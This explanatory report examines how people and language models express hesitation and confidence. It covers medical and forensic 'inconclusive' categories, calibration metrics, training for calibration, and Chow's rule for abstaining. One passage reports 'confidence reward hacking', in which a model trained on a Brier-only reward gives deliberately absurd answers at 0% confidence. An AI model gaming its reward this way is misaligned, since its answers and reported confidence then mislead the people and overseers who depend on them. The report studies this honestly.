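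Moore and colleagues contrast these volunteers with the political experts in an earlier survey, who were persistently overconfident. The experts lacked timely feedback, but they also lacked training, practice with probabilities and any reward for accuracy. Weather forecasters differ from doctors in similar ways, and they also predict the same few kinds of event every day. Feedback probably explains part of the volunteers' and forecasters' advantage, but we can't tell how much from these comparisons.

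### People and language models on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how confident they were. In one task, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions, with each chatbot answering the full set 100 times. Each question asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last column of the table shows discrimination, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

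| | Right answers (of 22) | Expected beforehand | Estimated afterwards | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 50% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 48% |

Before they started, people on average expected to score about as well as they would by guessing, and they did. But individuals misjudged their own scores by an average of 3.5 questions, compared with 2.2 for Claude Sonnet and 2.5 for Claude Haiku. People's confidence in each answer was useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Confidence was a slightly better guide for three of the four chatbots.

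The questions were deliberately obscure, and people who are mostly guessing have little knowledge to base their confidence on. In another task, people guessed what 20 sketches showed. They got 12.4 right on average, and their discrimination was 79%, about the same as ChatGPT's 76%. People also judged their performance a little more accurately after the game than before it, while ChatGPT became more overconfident. It predicted a score of 13.2, got 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 on average but estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can learn from how hard a task feels while they are doing it, and that chatbots can't.

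These chatbots are now old. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, and accuracy was 79%. The models showed the same hard-easy effect as people.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was only 9.6%. Across all four margins, the five models marketed as reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on average (53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy), while the six ordinary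 chat models were overconfident (66.5% and 52.8%). The hard-easy effect was less than a quarter as strong in the reasoning models.

No people took this test, so it shows only that the models' errors follow a human pattern. The resemblance isn't exact, since Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three older models responded even less to difficulty than people's does. Nothing in these comparisons suggests that designers should aim for human hesitation. On some tasks, a model that hesitated exactly as people do would choose what to leave undecided no better than chance.

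### An official category for doubtful cells

Some professions, such as thyroid cytology, have an official category for hesitation rather than leaving it to individual judgment. When a patient has a lump in the thyroid gland, a doctor can draw out some cells with a fine needle for a cytopathologist to examine under a microscope. According to *Malignancy rates for Bethesda III subcategories in thyroid fine needle aspiration biopsy*, about 60% of the lumps turn out benign and 10% are clearly malignant, but the cells alone aren't enough to diagnose the remaining 30%.

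Most laboratories report the result in one of the six categories of the Bethesda System. The third is "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS), for cells that look abnormal, but not abnormal enough for one of the more suspicious categories. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* (2023) explain that each category has an estimated risk of cancer and a recommended course of action, which a bare "don't know" would lack. For AUS, the doctor may take a second sample, order a molecular test of the cells or recommend surgery to get a firm diagnosis. The Bethesda System also recommends that laboratories use AUS for no more than about 10% of samples, which discourages cytopathologists from avoiding every difficult decision.

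In practice, the meaning of AUS is less firm than this suggests. In *Low reproducibility of equivocal categories of the Bethesda System* (Słowińska-Klencka, Klencki and colleagues, 2021), five experienced cytopathologists from three centres independently reclassified samples from 213 lumps originally placed in AUS or one of the other two equivocal categories, and their agreement was poor. This was a hard test, because it left out the clear cases on which they would have agreed. Still, whether a patient gets an AUS result evidently depends partly on who looks at the cells.

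The cancer risk implied by the same AUS result also varies widely. *Risk of malignancy and necessity of completion thyroidectomy* notes that the official estimate has risen from 5–15% to 13–30%. *Surgical Outcome and Malignant Risk Factors in Patients With Thyroid Nodule* cites recent studies that put the risk at 31% to 47%, and adds that the use of AUS has grown since the system was introduced.

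Some of this variation comes from how doctors measure the risk. They can confirm the diagnosis only in patients who have surgery, and surgeons tend to operate on the more worrying lumps. *Histopathological Outcomes of Thy3 Thyroid Nodules* describes a centre that uses the British equivalent of the Bethesda System. When the centre began to operate routinely on less worrying lumps too, the cancer rate among its indeterminate cases fell from 33.9% to 24.3%. The centre attributes the drop mainly to the larger number of patients counted.

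The European guidelines address this variation by having each laboratory calculate its own cancer rates. This makes AUS usable even where laboratories set different thresholds for it, as long as the doctor reading the report knows the local rate. The next step is harder to guarantee because molecular tests are expensive and many hospitals can't offer them. None of these studies compares patients under systems with and without AUS, so they don't establish that the category improves treatment.

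### How to score "inconclusive"

Forensic firearms examiners compare the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes three subcategories of "inconclusive", for marks that favour a match, a difference or neither.

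Examiners' published error rates are low. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons. The estimated false identification rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and the estimated false elimination rate was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. Among the examiners, 80% made no errors on bullets and 79% made none on cartridge cases.

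How reassuring such figures are depends on how the inconclusive answers are counted. Suppose two examiners each compare 100 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. The first correctly eliminates 64, wrongly identifies one and calls 35 inconclusive. The second also wrongly identifies one, but eliminates only 19 and calls 80 inconclusive. Both have an error rate of 1% across all comparisons, but if inconclusive answers are left out, the rates are about 1.5% and 5%. In general, leaving them out raises the error rate more for examiners who give more of them.

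| How the scorer treats "inconclusive" | First examiner's error rate | Second examiner's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 1 of 100 = 1% | 1 of 100 = 1% |
| Left out | 1 of 65 = 1.5% | 1 of 20 = 5% |
| As an error | 36 of 100 = 36% | 81 of 100 = 81% |

If inconclusive answers count as correct, the two examiners look equally good, and one who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. Leaving these answers out gives the selective error, which measures how reliable an examiner's definite answers are but not how often the examiner gives one. Counting them all as errors penalises an examiner for admitting that a damaged bullet has no usable marks.

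A similar dispute arose over a study of handwriting examiners. The psychologist Kukucka objected that the study had in effect counted inconclusive answers as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues replied in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that they had counted these answers as neither errors nor correct answers. Both descriptions can be true. Dividing the first examiner's false identifications by all 100 comparisons gives an error rate of 1%, the same as if the 35 inconclusive answers had been correct. But the rate of correct eliminations is only 64%, so a reader who sees both rates can tell that some comparisons are unaccounted for. Hicklin and colleagues say that they also reported the rate Kukucka preferred.

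*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a field study of 228 American examiners, reports that definite answers were rarely wrong but that a substantial share of answers were inconclusive. When the scoring included inconclusive answers, the share of same-gun pairs identified and the share of different-gun pairs eliminated were both markedly lower.

"Inconclusive" was also more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns than when they came from the same gun. In this study, that answer was therefore evidence that the guns were different, which would favour the defendant in a trial. A juror who took it as neutral, or as a near match, would be misled.

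Scoring also affects how examiners are likely to behave. If only wrong definite answers count against them, "inconclusive" is the safest response to any difficult comparison. Kalai and colleagues describe the opposite incentive for language models, whose benchmarks reward guessing. Either incentive makes hesitation a worse guide to real doubt.

One safeguard is to check the inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a laboratory that tests its examiners with cases whose true answer it knows. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" in these tests has to record the reason, and a second examiner checks the decision. The article compares "inconclusive" to the detection limit of a drug test, the level below which the test can't tell whether a substance is present. According to the article, such answers are unavoidable, but an "inconclusive" may be a mistake when the marks should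 have allowed a definite answer. These checks provide some of the monitoring that cytology gets from its recommended maximum. But a firearms examiner can't always get better evidence, whereas a doctor can usually take another sample.

### A third verdict with no next step

Until the end of 2025, Scottish criminal courts had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. "Not proven" had the same legal effect as "not guilty", although it sounds like an undecided state. The accused went free, and the verdict required no further investigation or new trial. According to Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform*, critics said that the verdict confused juries and denied victims closure.

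The Scottish Parliament voted by 71 to 46 to abolish the not proven verdict, and the change has applied to new trials since January 1, 2026. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) says the aim was to make decisions clearer, fairer and more transparent. Lawyers still had significant concerns about the effects days before the change, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025).

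Confusion about "not proven" is understandable, because it had the same legal effect as "not guilty". The reform also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. A jury that splits nine to six in favour of guilt can no longer convict, so jurors' doubts now have a legal effect that "not proven" did not give them.

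## How a machine's confidence is measured and calibrated

Several numbers from a language model could serve as its confidence in an answer. Researchers judge these numbers by calibration and discrimination, and a number can be perfect on one measure and useless on the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *q*, a fraction *q* of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Calibration is always relative to a particular set of questions, so a system can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on law.

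Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n*ₖ in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence misses accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

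The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). For every confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of about 90% and Gemma 62%.

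The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the system reports *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is zero only if the system reports *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*, because reporting anything but the true probability cannot improve it. The second term is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so a system scores better if it separates answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong.

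The table compares three invented systems that each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| System | Confidence it reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every question | 0 | 0.16 | 50% |
| B | 95% on 80 questions (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 87.5% |
| C | 90% on the 80 it gets right, 70% on the 20 it gets wrong | 0.22 | 0.11 | 100% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out doubtful cases because it reports the same number for every answer, right or wrong. Correcting that number wouldn't help. System C is badly calibrated, since none of its "70%" answers are right, but withholding every answer below 80% confidence would catch all 20 errors and no correct answers. Anyone with a record of C's past answers could also correct its numbers. Calibration matters when someone has to weigh the confidence against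 the harm an error would do, because that requires an accurate probability and not just a ranking.

### Where the number comes from

There are five common sources of confidence in a language model's answer, and they differ in cost and in the access they require.

| Source | Extra work per question | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | None | The model's token probabilities |
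| Stated percentage | None, or one more request | Nothing |
| Asking whether the answer is true | One more request | Token probabilities |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several more answers | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same |
| Classifier reading activations | Almost none | Access to the model's internals, and many graded answers to train on |

The probability of an answer works best as a measure of confidence for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks with length, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. The geometric mean still measures confidence in a particular wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens,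 Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The model could be almost certain of the city and still give none of these wordings a high probability.

Reasoning causes the opposite problem by inflating the probability a model gives its answer. Once a model has written "so the answer must be Paris" in its intermediate steps, "Paris" is nearly certain to follow, even if those steps were weak. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found an ECE of 0.36 for a reasoning model's answer probabilities on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The AUROC was 72%, so the inflated probabilities still helped somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

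A stated percentage is the only measure of a model's confidence that requires nothing but text. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer, and asks for a number from 0 to 100. The result depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in the same answers again with reworded but equivalent prompts, and the number moved by 4 to 8 points on average. With a cut-off at 80%, that changed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

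Kadavath and colleagues (2022) proposed showing a model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of the token for "true", called *P(True)*, as the measure of confidence. This avoids relying on a number the model writes. Models can favour an option because of its position, so *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) presents the two options in both orders and averages the results. Researchers must still check the result against graded answers before treating it as the probability that an answer is right. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 to 0.34 on science questions with this method, compared with 0.38 when confidence was measured by the average likelihood of its answers. When the method fails, it is typically because the model has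 the same misconceptions when judging an answer as it had when writing it.

Measuring agreement requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers can differ. The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how a language-inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *s* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*s* ln *s* over the groups. Ten answers that all mean Paris have an entropy of 0, whatever their wording. Seven answers for Paris, two for Rome and one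 for Berlin give 0.80, and ten different cities give 2.30.

Sampling extra answers can be worth the added computation. On questions about data in tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 52% and an ECE of 0.30 for stated percentages, 57% and 0.28 for P(True), and 75% and 0.10 for agreement among five answers. Semantic entropy discriminated about as well as simple agreement. But Meyer and colleagues found that stated percentages did better than agreement on 100 trivia questions, with AUROCs of 94% and 96% for two models, compared with 79% and 77% for agreement with three further answers. One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to ignore. No ranking of the methods seems to hold for every task and model.

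Agreement among repeated answers can mislead as a measure of confidence, because a model may keep giving the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them, although it was only slightly more accurate overall. When mini reasoned before answering, its error rate in high-agreement cases fell to 28%. The models date from 2025. The students also wrote their own prompts, but Ding found the same difference in agreement between the two models in a smaller test with a fixed prompt.

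### Reading a model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict whether a model's answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a variant that predicts semantic entropy from activations, without generating the extra answers otherwise needed to estimate it.

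Probes often fail on new kinds of question. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, M R and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 77% on other TriviaQA questions, 65% on a second dataset and 54% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also reports nearly random performance outside the training data.

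One explanation is that probes learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, a probe can do well by detecting length. Bhandari and colleagues removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Right answers appeared equally often with each word, and so did wrong answers, so neither length nor the added word was enough on its own to make the prediction. The new probe scored 76% on TriviaQA, slightly less than the ordinary probe, but 74% and 65% on the other two datasets. Across three models and two unfamiliar datasets, it beat the ordinary probe in five of six comparisons.

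This is good evidence that small models carry some information about correctness from one dataset to another, but the remedy is only partial. For the three models, AUROC on PopQA was between 57% and 68%, so the probe still failed to separate many errors from right answers.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct probabilities that are all overconfident in the same way. It divides every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. The probability of answer *i* becomes exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all answers *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the logit for answer *i*.

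Suppose three answers have logits of 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded). A temperature of 4 divides the logits by 4, giving 1, 0.25 and 0, and the probabilities become 54%, 26% and 20%. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the system still chooses the first answer and its accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

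To set the temperature *T*, developers use a *calibration set*, a batch of questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on. They choose the *T* that gives the right answers the highest average log probability. A single confident error lowers this average a lot, so an overconfident model gets a temperature above 1.

Fitting the single number *T* takes little data, but a very small calibration set is risky. If the model gets every question in the set right, the fit keeps improving as *T* approaches 0, and the procedure pushes the model's confidence to 100% on every question. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can only reduce confidence.

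Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. The idea became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time became more accurate but less well calibrated, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

Temperature scaling corrects calibration but does little for discrimination. With two possible answers, confidence always rises with the gap between their logits, so dividing all the gaps by the same number doesn't change which cases rank as most doubtful. With more answers the ranking can change, but the procedure adds no information about which answers are wrong. It can't help system A in the table.

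A correction fitted to one set of questions also may not work as well on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks (2021)* cites earlier work on image classifiers in which calibration and accuracy both deteriorated as the data changed. Moon found a similar problem in language models. When Moon fitted the correction to the test questions themselves, an external cut-off of 50% on corrected P(True) worked well. When the correction was fitted to TriviaQA, a cut-off of 75% on PopQA scored worse than a prompt that only told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

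### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of correcting the number afterwards, developers can train the model to report a better one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence *q* after the answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, this is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

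The reward for accuracy is essential because, under the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence loses a quarter of a point, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing. A model that always gave such absurd answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows that it can happen on ordinary datasets.

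Adding a point for a right answer may not be enough to keep an absurd answer from scoring best. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With the added point, an answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with almost no confidence scores about 0. Tan and colleagues derive the general conditions under which a reward avoids this problem. They also construct rewards that meet these conditions and punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained on these rewards tend to err in the intended direction.

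Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they had deleted one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table gives the results on that dataset and the average over six others.

| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.40 | 54% |
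| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Reward with Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 | 68% |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On other questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, a large error for anyone setting a cut-off. Even there, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, so the training did more than lower its confidence overall.

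Supervised training leaves a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models (2026)* reports that training reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar data when confidence was averaged over the repeated answers that agreed with the majority.

### What the training teaches

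Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, offer an explanation for this gap. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. For example, models trained on surgery and psychiatry had to predict their accuracy in ophthalmology.

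Before training, the confidence percentages the models output had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the researchers measured confidence after training from the models' activations rather than their text.

Yax and colleagues then asked what this confidence measured. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also computed the model's *output consistency*, which is 0 if it spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. The formula is 1 − *H*/ln *M*, where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options.

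In a hypothetical example, a model gives four options probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it isn't. A confidence score that follows consistency will be high in both cases, so the error goes undetected.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model almost always chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, although the model did much worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

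The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data, because the models had trained on other arithmetic problems, including multiplication by larger numbers, and were tested on multiplication by a single digit. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their confidence still followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence reflected accuracy better the more a question resembled the training questions.

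During training, the models learned early on to follow consistency, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned later to predict their real accuracy, but only for questions like those they had seen. Yax and colleagues compare this second ability to that of an outside observer who has seen how well someone usually answers questions on a subject. The observer can tell little about how that person would do on an unfamiliar subject, whereas the model can gauge how concentrated its own probabilities are on any subject.

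Yax and colleagues repeated the training with activations from the middle of the network to test whether the classifier had detected consistency only because it used the last layer, from which the model computes its answer. The confidence still followed consistency, but the classifier lost most of its ability to predict accuracy in arithmetic.

Consistency is a fairly good guide to accuracy. Their correlation of 0.81 is high, and a competent model that strongly favours an answer is usually right. But Yax and colleagues argue that where a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, nothing inside it may distinguish the two. The experiment supports this only for small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Bhandari and colleagues found that some information about correctness carries over between datasets, but this doesn't settle whether models can make the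 distinction, because a probe that recognised a model's most likely answer would also do better than chance.

### How later training changes confidence

Pretrained models are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated if they had only been pretrained and answered without reasoning first. The proposed explanation extends Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining from tokens to meanings. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of all the wordings of its most likely answer. This correction requires the model to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Reasoning first makes that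 difficult, and instruction training with reinforcement learning has a different objective, so calibration gets worse in both cases.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Tulu 3 through its later training. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published every intermediate stage. The researchers gave the model the same 22,267 trivia questions at each stage and counted the answers whose tokens had a mean probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

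| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After imitating sample answers | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After learning from preferences | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but this exaggerates the loss of reliability, because confident correct answers also became nearly four times as common. Among answers given with more than 95% confidence, 4% were wrong at the start, which is consistent with that level of confidence, and 13% were wrong at the end.

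Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of pretrained and finished models and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the finished ones. Removing the chat format from the prompt reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the same pretrained Llama model (23, 38 and 63). Moon's results for four other series of open models agree on the direction of the change. In one of those series, Tulu 3, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 points between supervised training and preference training.

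*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)* argues that this results from developers' priorities, because training improves what benchmarks measure and benchmarks rarely measure calibration. Damani and colleagues' results support the argument, since changing the reward reversed the effect.

Different kinds of later training also affect confidence differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They first tested whether the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The AUROC was 59% for the original model, 53% after training to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and 64% after distillation, in which the stronger model graded each token of the copy's own attempts. After reinforcement learning it was 32%, which means the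 model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

Once the reasoning was complete, the model trained by reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence signal. Li and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took the most common answer among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised that model's accuracy from 57% to 63% but lowered the accuracy of the other two trained models by about 5 points each. A model's confidence can therefore be misleading at the start of its reasoning and useful at the end, so a designer has to test it at the point where the system will use it.

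### Errors that a model repeats

Errors are hardest to catch when a model is confident in them and repeats them. When Huang and colleagues asked finished models the same questions ten more times, the models repeated 68% of their confident errors. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 78% in the pretrained models, but only 51% in the finished ones, barely better than chance. In Meyer and colleagues' test, where stated percentages did so well, all the extra answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

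Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, rather than errors that a model repeats. They called the arbitrary errors "confabulations", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured? (2026)* uses the same word for errors that persist when the prompt changes. It reports that these persistent errors are much harder to detect by asking about uncertainty, and much harder to correct, than errors that come and go.

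Huang and colleagues tried five ways to reduce confident errors without changing the model, including prompting it to be cautious, asking it to check its answer, and taking a vote among several answers. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident right answers. Changing the training worked better. Preference training normally keeps widening the gap between the logits of preferred and rejected answers. Limiting that gap, more tightly when the model was uncertain, reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

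A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

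## How a confidence estimate becomes a decision not to answer

A designer sets a confidence threshold below which the system doesn't answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, so a confidence of 80% may be plenty for a film recommendation but far too low for a drug dose. It also depends on what happens to the undecided cases.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

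*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the system should answer above that confidence and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, 75% if the penalty is three times the reward, and 90% if it is nine times. Ordinary accuracy scores have no penalty for errors, so the threshold is zero.

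Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual version, the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for abstaining, and the system answers if its best answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. This is equivalent to the version with points, where abstaining is 1 point worse than being right and an error is 1 + *L* points worse, so *c* is 1/(1 + *L*).

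Test designers can create the same incentive in several ways. Kalai and colleagues note that a penalty of 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, where *t* is the threshold, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *t* on average. According to the paper, such a rule gives a model a reason to abstain at the right times but doesn't provide it with its chance of being right.

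Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases, with a confidence of 0.98 in 600 answers, 0.80 in 250 and 0.60 in 150. It will get about 12, 50 and 60 of them wrong, or 122 in all. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 10 and an undecided answer scores 0, Chow's threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The system would therefore answer only the first 600 cases, earning 588 points and losing 120, for a total of 468. If it answered everything, it would score −342.

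The figure of 122 errors is calculated from the confidence estimates alone, without an answer key, so its accuracy depends on how well calibrated they are. Chow's paper shows more generally that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the system rejects at each threshold.

### When a reviewer takes the case

Chow's rule treats every abstention as equally costly. If a person takes over the case, the average cost is *h* + *r* × *L*, where *h* is the cost of a review and *r* the reviewer's error rate. The machine's own answer costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so it should answer if

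*p* > 1 − *r* − *h*/*L*.

Some experiments in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) penalize deferring to an expert by the expert's errors plus a fixed fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) expresses the same idea as a comparison, in which asking an expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

In the example, suppose a review costs 1, an error costs 10 and a right answer costs nothing. If reviewers err on 5% of cases, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85. The machine answers the 600 cases at 0.98 and defers the other 400. Its 12 errors cost 120, the reviews cost 400 and the reviewers' 20 errors cost 200, for a total of 720.

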